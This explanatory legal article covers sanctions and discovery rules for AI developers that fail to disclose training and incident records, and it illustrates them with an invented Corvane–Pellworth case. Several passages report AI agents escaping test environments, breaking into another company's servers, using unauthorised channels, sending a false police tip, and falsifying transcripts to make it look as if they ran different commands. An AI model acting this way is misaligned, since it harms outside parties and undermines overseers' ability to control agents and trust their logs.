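# Sanctions for failing to disclose AI training and incident records

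## Orders to disclose AI records and the ways of disobeying them

Courts, regulators and legislatures can issue a disclosure order, which requires an AI developer to hand over records of how it trained a model or of what a model did when something went wrong. A statute can also impose a reporting duty, which requires the developer to disclose such information without being asked. A sanction is any legal consequence of disobeying either one, from a fine to a ruling that the court will assume the missing record was unfavorable to the developer.

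These orders matter because the developer usually holds nearly all the evidence. Someone hurt by a faulty ladder still has the ladder to examine, but an author whose book went into a training set, or a firm whose servers an AI system broke into, has only outward traces at best. The developer also has a motive to withhold the rest. As Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a candid incident report may lay out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. That information would be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to a safety engineer.

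### What the records are and who holds them

Training records are the datasets, source lists, licences, code, logs and internal messages that show what a developer trained a model on and how. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI's tentative explanation was that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts the episode and recommends that developers keep a change log for every new model version, covering the data, feedback and learning methods used. An outsider would need records like these to test OpenAI's explanation, and only OpenAI could supply them.

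Output logs are stored conversations between users and a deployed model, and the developer holds these too. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations in the ordinary course of business, according to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders to give 20 million of them, with identifying details removed, to the news organisations and others suing it over copyright. Developers largely choose how long to keep such logs. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored unless the law required it.

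Incident records are the agent transcripts, monitoring logs, alerts, crash data and internal reports that show what an AI system did when something went wrong. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own with tools such as a browser or a command line. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test. The alert is an incident record, as are any messages the staff exchanged about it and the transcripts of what each agent read, wrote and did, including the reasoning it produced before acting.

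After an incident, the developer has the record of the agent's steps, but the affected company has the audit logs of its own systems, as an executive of the security vendor Mitiga observes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The company's logs are useful because an agent can tamper with the developer's record. At OpenAI's request, researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, though METR considered the falsification small-scale.

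### Who can demand them

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can ask the other for relevant documents during a stage called discovery. If one side refuses, the other can go to the judge, who may issue a production order. The plaintiffs' side obtained the ChatGPT logs this way. If a party disobeys the order, the party that won it can ask the court for a sanction without first getting another order.

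A subpoena can reach people outside the lawsuit, such as a cloud provider that stored the developer's data or a contractor who labelled it. A lawyer in the case can usually issue one without involving the judge. If the recipient ignores it, the lawyer has to ask a court to compel compliance or punish the refusal.

Regulators write their own demands for records, and American and European law treat these demands differently. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, uses a civil investigative demand, which journalists often call a subpoena. It sent one each to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, seeking documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A recipient can ask the Commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the recipient still does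 not comply, the Commission may petition a federal district court to enforce the demand, according to the FTC's *A Brief Overview of the Federal Trade Commission's Investigative, Law Enforcement, and Rulemaking Authority*.

Enforcing an FTC demand in court takes time. According to the FTC's petition (2019), the agency sent a demand to a company named Fully Accountable in September 2018, the company objected in October, and the Commission rejected the objections in November. The agency went to court the following February. The FTC argued in *Federal Trade Commission's Opposition to Fully Accountable, LLC's Petition to Enforce* (2019) that a recipient may not challenge a demand in court until the agency itself seeks enforcement. But a recipient that does nothing risks little before a judge rules.

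Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information under the EU's AI Act from any provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many different tasks) without going to a judge. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the first of three escalating powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can impose those fines by its own decision, and it sent its first requests on 29 August 2026, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The same commentary notes that, under related rules for certain AI systems built on top of models, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for the Act, can also send a "simple" request. A company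 may lawfully ignore such a request, but it can be fined if it answers incorrectly.

Legislatures have less power in practice to compel disclosure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September 2026 with 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident and a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The letter was not legally binding. A committee with the necessary authority can follow up with a binding subpoena, but Congress ordinarily relies on federal prosecutors or a civil suit to enforce one, so enforcement also involves a judge.

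Under a reporting duty, developers must disclose incidents without being asked. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can enforce the law in court, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Deciding which incidents must be reported is harder. A state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

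In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, announced that every AI company must disclose incidents involving its models. Its statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Until there is a penalty for failing to disclose, a developer can treat the requirement as a strong recommendation.

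### Six ways to fail

Open refusal is the simplest way to disobey a disclosure order. The company admits that it has the records but refuses to hand them over. Both sides know what is in dispute, and a court can rule on the company's objection.

Delay is harder to define. House members asked OpenAI for internal logs of the Hugging Face incident by 24 August 2026, and OpenAI supplied some of them on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) (the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright). A week may do little harm, and OpenAI could legally have declined the request. Longer delays occur before a company knows it has something to report. An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic took 72 days to detect it, according to TechRadar. A deadline that runs from discovery,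 as California's does, would not have started until then, so such a rule gives more time to companies that monitor their agents less closely.

The House members also complained that OpenAI had sent only some of the logs. The outside review of the Hugging Face incident had gaps even though OpenAI cooperated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. METR (2026) found the first set of transcripts incomplete and received a more comprehensive one in mid-August. Redwood Research counts over a thousand unredacted transcripts in all, and both groups praised OpenAI's openness. OpenAI was under no order to share these records. An investigator dealing with a less cooperative developer would meet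 the same gaps and have no easy way to detect them.

Handing over unreadable records should be grouped with handing over only some of them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store logs with timestamps and identifiers for the session, the model and the component that produced each entry. A company that removes this information can deliver millions of lines of text from which no reader could work out the order of events.

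A false statement about what exists ("we have no transcripts from that week") is the most damaging failure, because the requesting side can rarely check it. In Europe, Article 91 keeps a company fully responsible for what its lawyers supply on its behalf. A company that hands over an exact copy of a transcript that an agent had falsified has not lied, unless it knew of the falsification and vouched for the transcript anyway.

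Destroying relevant records is a legal wrong when the company has a duty to preserve them. That duty begins once the company reasonably expects litigation or an investigation, or once an order or statute requires preservation. Spoliation is the loss, alteration or destruction of evidence in breach of that duty. A company can commit it without anyone deleting records by hand, for example by leaving on a setting that erases logs after 30 days.

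Finally, the company may never have kept the record. That breaks a rule only if one required the company to keep it, and American rules require little record-keeping for incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document of the federal standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), lists ten voluntary practices, including collecting and retaining evidence. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect an outsider, and also defines near-misses. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers of the most advanced models must preserve.

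### What a sanction is for

Sanctions serve four purposes, so a court or regulator that applies the same sanction to all these failures will often choose one that doesn't fit the purpose. A sanction can coerce a company by making continued disobedience more painful than compliance. It can compensate the other side for the money and time it lost because of the failure. It can make up for missing evidence by putting the case roughly where it would have stood with the record. It can also punish the company, to deter it and others from doing the same in future. One sanction may serve more than one purpose. For example, a court that tells the jury to assume an erased log was unfavorable to the company that erased it both makes up for the missing evidence and punishes the company.

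| Failure | Coerce | Compensate | Repair the evidence | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Main purpose: the record exists and the company can still produce it | Legal costs of forcing the issue | If the refusal outlasts the pressure | If the company defies a clear order |
| Delay | Main purpose while the delay lasts | Main purpose once the record has arrived | If the record comes too late to use | If the company stalls repeatedly |
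| Partial or unreadable production | Main purpose: the rest still exists | Cost of sorting and chasing | For any part that stays missing | If the company chose the gaps |
| False statement about what exists | Only after someone exposes it | Cost of finding out | If the lie hid a record now lost | Main purpose |
| Destruction | Useless, unless a copy survives | Cost of rebuilding the facts from other sources | Main purpose | If deliberate |
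| Record never kept | Only for the future: an order to start keeping it | Only if the company had a duty to keep it | Main purpose, if the law provides a substitute | Only if the company had a duty to keep it |

The failures differ most sharply in the first column. Pressure such as a daily fine can make a company produce a record it still has, but it cannot recover an erased transcript. A false statement about whether the record exists does extra damage because the judge then cannot tell which row of the table applies.

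### An invented case: Corvane and Pellworth

Suppose Corvane, an American developer with an annual turnover of $2 billion, is testing an agent that looks for security flaws. Between 3 and 6 March the agent leaves its test environment in 60 runs, finds an exposed password and copies customer files from the servers of Pellworth, a freight company. A monitoring alert goes off at Corvane on 4 March. The engineer on call reads it and lets the test continue.

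Pellworth discovers the intrusion in its access logs, traces it to Corvane, and on 25 March sends a letter saying it will sue and asking Corvane to keep everything. Corvane's systems erase transcripts after 30 days unless someone intervenes, so all 60 still exist on that date. Pellworth puts its loss at $40 million. It can prove from its logs that the agent entered its systems and what the agent took, but not what instructions the agent had, what reasoning it produced on the way in, or what Corvane's staff knew on 4 March. A federal judge orders Corvane to produce the 60 transcripts by 1 June, including reasoning, commands and timestamps, along with the alert and the staff messages about it.

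Corvane's lawyers might refuse outright, claiming trade secrets. They might deliver the records in September, a week before trial, or deliver them on time but with only 45 of the 60 runs and the reasoning removed. They might say that automatic deletion erased everything when a full copy remains in an engineer's test folder. Automatic deletion might really have erased everything in early April because nobody acted on Pellworth's letter. Or Corvane might have turned off transcript storage in January to save money, two months before the agent accessed Pellworth's servers.

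## The duty to keep records and the accepted reasons for not producing them

If Corvane turned off transcript storage in January, Pellworth has little basis for a complaint in an American court, because nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit then. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", but not to create documents it lacks. Rule 37(e), which governs lost electronic records, applies only to information that a party should have preserved for litigation.

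This limit is sensible because no company can know which of its files a future opponent will want. A general duty to keep everything would be expensive and, in Europe, would conflict with data-protection law, which lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it. However, the limit also gives AI developers a perverse incentive to record less about their agents, so that there is less anyone can later order them to hand over.

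### When the duty to preserve begins

In American courts, a company's duty to keep records begins when a reasonable company in its position would have expected litigation, so Corvane cannot escape the duty by showing that its managers never thought about being sued. Once the duty begins, the company must suspend routine deletion, a step lawyers call a litigation hold.

Corvane's duty to keep its records began no later than Pellworth's letter of 25 March. The oldest transcripts were due for deletion on 2 April, so the company had eight days to switch off the deletion timer. Pellworth could argue that the duty began on 4 March, when the engineer read the alert, but that depends on what the alert contained. The engineer should have expected a complaint if it showed an agent copying another firm's customer files, but perhaps not if it showed only unusual network traffic.

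Plaintiffs owe the same duty, and it often starts earlier for them because they know first that they are going to sue. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and its sister company X Corp. are suing Apple and OpenAI under competition law. In a February brief, OpenAI (2026) argued that the two plaintiffs had destroyed relevant communications and asked for an order to stop them. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI alleged that xAI had routed messages about every part of its business through message-deleting tools while already planning to sue. OpenAI is not a neutral source, since it competes with xAI and is a defendant in the case, and the court had not ruled on the accusation when 9to5Mac reported it.

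A judge can also order a company to preserve records. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the New York copyright cases against OpenAI, told the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI asked her to narrow the order. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, she refused because she thought it too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate. The parties later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025, though OpenAI kept most of the logs it had already set aside. It made sense to order preservation before judging proportionality, because a court can lift an overly broad order later but cannot recover deleted logs.

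Signs that evidence may be lost can also lead to earlier production. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that former Apple employees had taken trade secrets to OpenAI's hardware group. *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (Welch, 2026) reported that Apple later accused OpenAI of actively destroying evidence, and that OpenAI replied that the dispute was "a mess of Apple's own making". OpenAI also objected that Apple's requests were too broad and that the ordinary exchange of evidence was about to start anyway.

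On 13 October Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request, calling its concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026). He was particularly troubled by messages in which two of the employees discussed wiping Apple-owned devices (TuttoTech, *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali*, 2026). OpenAI had five days to deliver material it had already collected and 14 days for the rest, including the guides and scripts it used to interview job candidates from Apple (Infobae, *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación*, 2026). Davila refused early access to OpenAI's research on batteries, power management and metal finishes. To speed up production, he only had to find a real danger that evidence would disappear, which is much easier to show than actual destruction.

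### Statutes that require developers to keep AI records

The duty to preserve records usually begins after something has gone wrong. Only a statute can require a developer to create them beforehand, and current statutes mostly require documents about a model rather than transcripts of what it did.

| Law | What the developer must keep | For how long | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (general-purpose models) | Technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation | The article sets no period | Since 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, from 2 August 2027 |
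| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Documentation of serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The article sets no period | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 (high-risk systems) | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (high-risk systems) | Automatic event logs under the provider's control | At least six months | The same dates as Article 18 |
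| California's SB 53 | The full text of safety documents that the developer published with redactions | Five years | Since 1 January 2026 |

High-risk systems are those used for purposes such as hiring, credit or policing, or built into regulated products. Their logging rules come closest to what Pellworth needs, because Article 12 requires logs that help trace how a system behaved. The EU had planned to apply most of these rules from August 2026 but postponed them that summer. An agent that looks for security flaws inside its developer's own test environment would probably fall outside the rules anyway.

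Article 53 documentation covers where the training data came from and how the provider selected it, which would help an author trying to find out whether a developer used her book. But the documentation only describes the data, so a provider can comply without keeping the dataset itself. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models supplies some of the missing retention periods. Companies that sign it promise to keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after release and data on serious incidents for at least five years.

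New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was originally stricter. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep their test results for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Later amendments rewrote the act to follow California's law and appear to have removed that clause. Even the original clause covered only tests of a model, so it might not have applied to Corvane's transcripts unless the run was part of a safety assessment.

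A breach of one of these statutes would not automatically help Pellworth either. The official notes to Rule 37(e) allow judges to consider a separate legal duty to keep a record, but warn that such duties often serve purposes unrelated to the lawsuit. A regulator could therefore fine a developer for a missing log even if the developer owes the plaintiff nothing for it.

### Records that do not exist or that someone else holds

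A company can fully answer a request for a record by truthfully reporting that it has none, and inability to comply is also a defence to contempt. Deciding whether a company has a record is harder when someone else holds it. Most American courts treat a document as under a party's control if the party has a legal right to obtain it, and some, including federal courts in New York, ask whether the party could obtain it in practice. Corvane would therefore have to retrieve transcripts that a cloud provider stores on its behalf, but it could not be expected to obtain copies held by Pellworth's rival.

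Companies can also limit their search so that it finds little. In xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI, the parties disputed which employees' files OpenAI had to search. In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to add the files of Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI. The judge asked for written arguments before deciding. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a response to a discovery request certifies that it is based on a reasonable inquiry, and courts must treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer.

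In a second order, about two weeks after his first, Judge Davila let Apple demand an account of what data, if any, had been deleted, when and why. This is a practical way to test a claim that records are gone, because it commits the company to an explanation that other evidence may contradict. The same order gave Apple logs of one employee's use of ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools since 23 January 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l'esame di un Mac mini*.

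### Disproportionate burden

Under Rule 26, a party can obtain material only if it is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) applied this test to a request for OpenAI's source code, which is among the most sensitive material an AI company has. xAI claims that Apple and OpenAI shut its chatbot, Grok, out of the iPhone by building in ChatGPT, and it wanted the code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok as well. OpenAI had already supplied technical descriptions of the relevant interfaces. It also offered to agree that neither side would rely on source code, or to drop related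 arguments that integration was technically infeasible.

Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused xAI's request in January 2026. He found the code irrelevant and added that, even for relevant code, a party seeking something so sensitive must first try to get the information another way. That requirement is an obstacle for anyone who starts by asking for everything, but it should not stop Pellworth. Sixty transcripts are a small burden in a $40 million case, and Pellworth has already taken what it can from its own access logs. A court would probably refuse a request for Corvane's entire training code, as Ray refused xAI's request.

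A court may also decline to enforce a request as written if it is too vague. In the Apple case, Judge Davila put off a demand for "Apple Originated Information" because he found the definition amorphous, and he gave Apple five days to consult the other side and file a narrower one.

### Legal privilege and the Capital One report

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so Corvane cannot make a transcript privileged by emailing it to its lawyers.

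Copying a lawyer into an ordinary business discussion does not justify withholding it either. In October 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal emails and messages about its training process and its deletion of pirated book datasets. She rejected the company's confidentiality claims for most of the documents because they did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). She had not yet ruled on OpenAI's communications with its attorneys about the deletion.

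Incident reports are more difficult because companies commission them both to fix the fault and to prepare for lawsuits. The standard test comes from a case about a data breach at Capital One, an American bank, which announced in July 2019 that an intruder had obtained personal information on about 100 million people in the United States. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same kind of work on the same payment terms, but Mandiant would now report to them. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

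A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's report on its data breach in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order the following month. To count as work product in that court, a document must exist because of litigation, and the company must show that it would not have prepared a substantially similar one anyway. Capital One could not show this because it had hired Mandiant for incident response before the breach and had classed the retainer as a business expense rather than a legal one. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

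Most large AI developers would have trouble passing the same test, because a company with a standing incident-response plan or a reporting duty has to investigate whether or not anyone sues. A company can lawfully protect some of the analysis by running a separate investigation to inform its lawyers. The retailer Target did this alongside an ordinary investigation after its 2013 data breach, and a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the disputed documents from the lawyers' inquiry. If a developer did the same, Pellworth would still get the transcripts, the alert and any routine engineering review. One drawback of the Capital One ruling is that a cautious lawyer may respond by asking the investigators not to write a report at all.

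Staff who ask a chatbot to help them analyse an incident create more records. Courts disagree about whether such records are protected from disclosure, so Corvane should not count on either result. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff of New York held that documents a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool were neither privileged nor work product, even though he later shared them with his attorney. One factor was that the provider's privacy policy let it collect and use what he typed, according to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. In June a Texas judge protected some of a litigant's ChatGPT conversations as work product, according to Martínez (2026), *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product*.

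### Trade secrets

American courts recognise no absolute privilege for trade secrets. A company that wants protection has to identify the secret and show how disclosure would hurt the company. If it succeeds, the judge can still order production under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A common version lets the opposing company's lawyers and outside experts read the documents, but not its own staff.

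Supervised inspection is stricter. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to examine training data on a secured computer with no internet connection. This arrangement lets the opposing experts run their tests without the company sending out a copy it cannot retrieve. A trade-secret claim therefore usually restricts how the other side sees a record, but seldom keeps the record from them. Corvane's refusal to produce anything would fail if Pellworth offered to read the transcripts under supervised inspection.

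A protective order cannot keep information confidential if a reporting duty requires the developer to publish it. xAI has challenged California's AB 2013 on this ground. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI systems available in the state to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources and owners of the data, the approximate size, any personal or copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it collected them. Developers do not have to publish model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the datasets themselves.

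xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is unconstitutionally vague. On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block enforcement while the case continues. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, because the company had not shown how its own datasets differed from those of competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. Bernal's decision concerned emergency relief, so xAI could still win with better evidence.

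A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), so Bernal's ruling is the latest known. Even if California wins, authors may not find their books in a summary, because AB 2013 does not expressly require a list of individual works. The law has no enforcement provision of its own, so the state's Attorney General would have to sue under a general unfair competition statute.

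### Users' privacy and foreign data law

Output logs contain other people's conversations, some of them very private, so developers' privacy concerns are fair. Judges have generally treated these concerns as a reason to remove details rather than to withhold the logs. For example, when OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to producing 20 million ChatGPT logs, the court relied on sampling, the removal of identifying details and a protective order to protect users (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*).

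In December 2026 OpenAI lost a related argument in the federal court in northern California, which it had asked to keep material from a user's ChatGPT logs secret. The user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's conversations with the shooter and the company's failure to alert the police. The material appeared in their complaints.

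On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the records. A party that wants to seal court records must give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in access, and she found that OpenAI had not. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she called blanket sealing "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions, mainly of practical instructions for making explosives and other weapons, and set 8 December for filing the rest publicly.

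OpenAI had given three reasons for secrecy, two of which were the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. The police took no position before the court, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest, and the provincial government opposed sealing. Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking a British Columbia court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports.

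The third reason was the Stored Communications Act, a US law that bars certain communications services from disclosing the contents of users' messages. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that Corley found OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, or to the second account that the shooter opened after OpenAI banned the first. The ruling leaves open whether the act covers chatbots. If an appeals court holds that it does, developers will have a lawful reason to withhold many users' conversations from plaintiffs, because the act has no general exception for civil lawsuits.

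A foreign law forbidding disclosure also does not stop an American court from ordering it, as the US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987). The judge weighs how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether there is another way to get it, and the interests of both countries. European data-protection law makes exceptions for legal claims. Negotiating an exclusion is often simpler. For example, the 2025 settlement of the ChatGPT preservation dispute left out conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

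### Self-incrimination

An incident can be a crime as well as a breach of contract or a regulatory failure, so a person asked for records may invoke the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. It protects people, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that people who hold a company's records cannot use this protection to withhold them. Randy Braswell, the sole shareholder of two companies, had resisted a subpoena for their records on the ground that handing them over would incriminate him. The Court ruled that he had to produce them because he held them on behalf of the companies, but that prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had produced them.

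Corvane's engineer could therefore refuse to testify about why he let the test continue on 4 March, if he had reason to fear prosecution. Neither he nor Corvane could use that fear to withhold the messages he wrote at work that day.

In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could demand documents and facts from a French chemicals company suspected of taking part in a cartel, even if they helped to prove an infringement. But the Commission could not force the company to give answers that would amount to admitting one. *Orkem* is a competition case, but the principle would probably also apply to requests under the AI Act. If so, the Commission could ask a developer for the alert, the time at which someone read it and that person's name. It would have a weaker legal basis for asking the developer to confirm that it had broken its duty to report.

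The two systems treat stored transcripts in much the same way, requiring the company to hand them over. They differ on written questions, where *Orkem* gives companies a limited right to stay silent that American companies do not have. English law protects companies more than either system, since a company can claim the privilege against self-incrimination itself unless Parliament has removed it.

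### What a well-drafted order can settle in advance

Pellworth's lawyers can deal with most of these objections before Corvane raises them. They should first ask for an immediate preservation order that names the 60 transcripts, the alert and the staff messages, suspends the 30-day timer, and covers backups and engineers' test folders. The two sides can argue about relevance and cost once the records are safe.

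The production order should define the records by date, system and format, so that Corvane cannot call the request vague or deliver the text without its timestamps. It should also cover records that contractors and cloud providers hold for Corvane. A protective order would address the trade-secret objection, along with an inspection room for the most sensitive technical material. Corvane could replace the names of Pellworth's customers with codes, provided that each customer keeps the same code throughout. Otherwise nobody could follow what the agent did with a file.

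Privilege needs more care because a judge cannot simply order Corvane to give it up. The order can set an early deadline for Corvane to list every document it withholds and the reason for each. It can also provide, under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that handing over a privileged document does not waive the privilege. Corvane then has less excuse to spend months checking each message before releasing any.

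The order can require a responsible officer to state under oath which records existed, which of them Corvane deleted, when, and on whose instructions. If the officer swears that storage was off from January and a full copy later turns up in a test folder, Corvane will have to explain a false statement as well as a missing record. However it is worded, the order cannot make Corvane produce transcripts it never stored or make an engineer testify against himself.

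## Contempt of court and fines that grow by the day

Suppose 1 June passes and Corvane has handed over nothing. It still has all 60 transcripts, but its lawyers think Corvane would lose the case if Pellworth read them. The judge can hold Corvane in contempt, a formal finding that it has disobeyed the court, and attach a penalty. Contempt suits this situation better than most sanctions because Corvane can still obey.

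### Civil and criminal contempt

A judge uses civil contempt to make a party obey a court order or to compensate the other side for the disobedience. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened, so complying later does not cancel the penalty. Someone accused of criminal contempt has the rights of a criminal defendant, including proof beyond reasonable doubt and, if the penalty is serious, a jury. A judge can impose a civil fine without a jury, after a hearing.

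The leading test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994). In 1989 a Virginia judge ordered a miners' union to stop blocking the entrances of two mining companies and threatening their staff. After finding 72 violations, the judge announced that he would fine the union $100,000 for each further violent violation and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. The union committed more than 400 further violations, and the fines passed $64 million, about $52 million of it payable to the state and two counties. The judge called these fines civil and held no jury trial.

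The Supreme Court ruled that the $52 million was a criminal penalty and that the union had been entitled to a jury. A fine for each day a party fails to do something is civil, because the party can stop it by obeying. But nothing the union did later could reduce a fine for a past violation. Announcing the fines in advance did not make them civil either, because ordinary criminal laws also set out their penalties beforehand. A fine can also be civil if it compensates someone, but these fines were not calculated from the companies' losses. The Court also gave weight to the fact that the judge had in effect written a code of conduct for the union and then policed it for months across much of the state.

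Corvane's order is an easy case under this test. It requires one identifiable act, delivering specified records, so a daily fine for not delivering them would be civil. An order that told a developer to log every agent run for two years and report each escape within 24 hours, at $100,000 per lapse, would look much more like the miners' injunction. The developer would have a good argument that the court could not fine it unless a jury convicted it.

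### What the judge must find

Civil contempt has three steps, according to *In re: Sealed Case* (2023), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. First, the court issues an order. If the party disobeys it, the court makes a conditional finding of contempt, naming a penalty and what the party must do to avoid it. If the party still does not comply, the court collects the penalty.

The side asking for contempt must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil case. The order must also have been clear, which is another reason for Pellworth to have the order define the records by date and system.

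A party may try to excuse itself by showing that it took every reasonable step to comply. The D.C. Circuit has not decided whether this defence exists, and it does not accept good faith alone as an excuse. If Corvane finds part of the order confusing, it should therefore ask the court for clarification before the deadline.

The other main defence is that the party cannot comply now. The U.S. Supreme Court set limits on this defence in *United States v. Rylander* (1983). In January 1979 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, summoned Rylander to produce the books of two corporations he was president of. He evaded court papers for months, missed the hearing and sent an unsworn letter denying any connection with either corporation. A judge ordered him to produce the books, but he turned up without them. At the contempt hearing he swore that he did not have them and had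 not given them to anyone. He then refused to answer the government's questions about this, citing his right not to incriminate himself.

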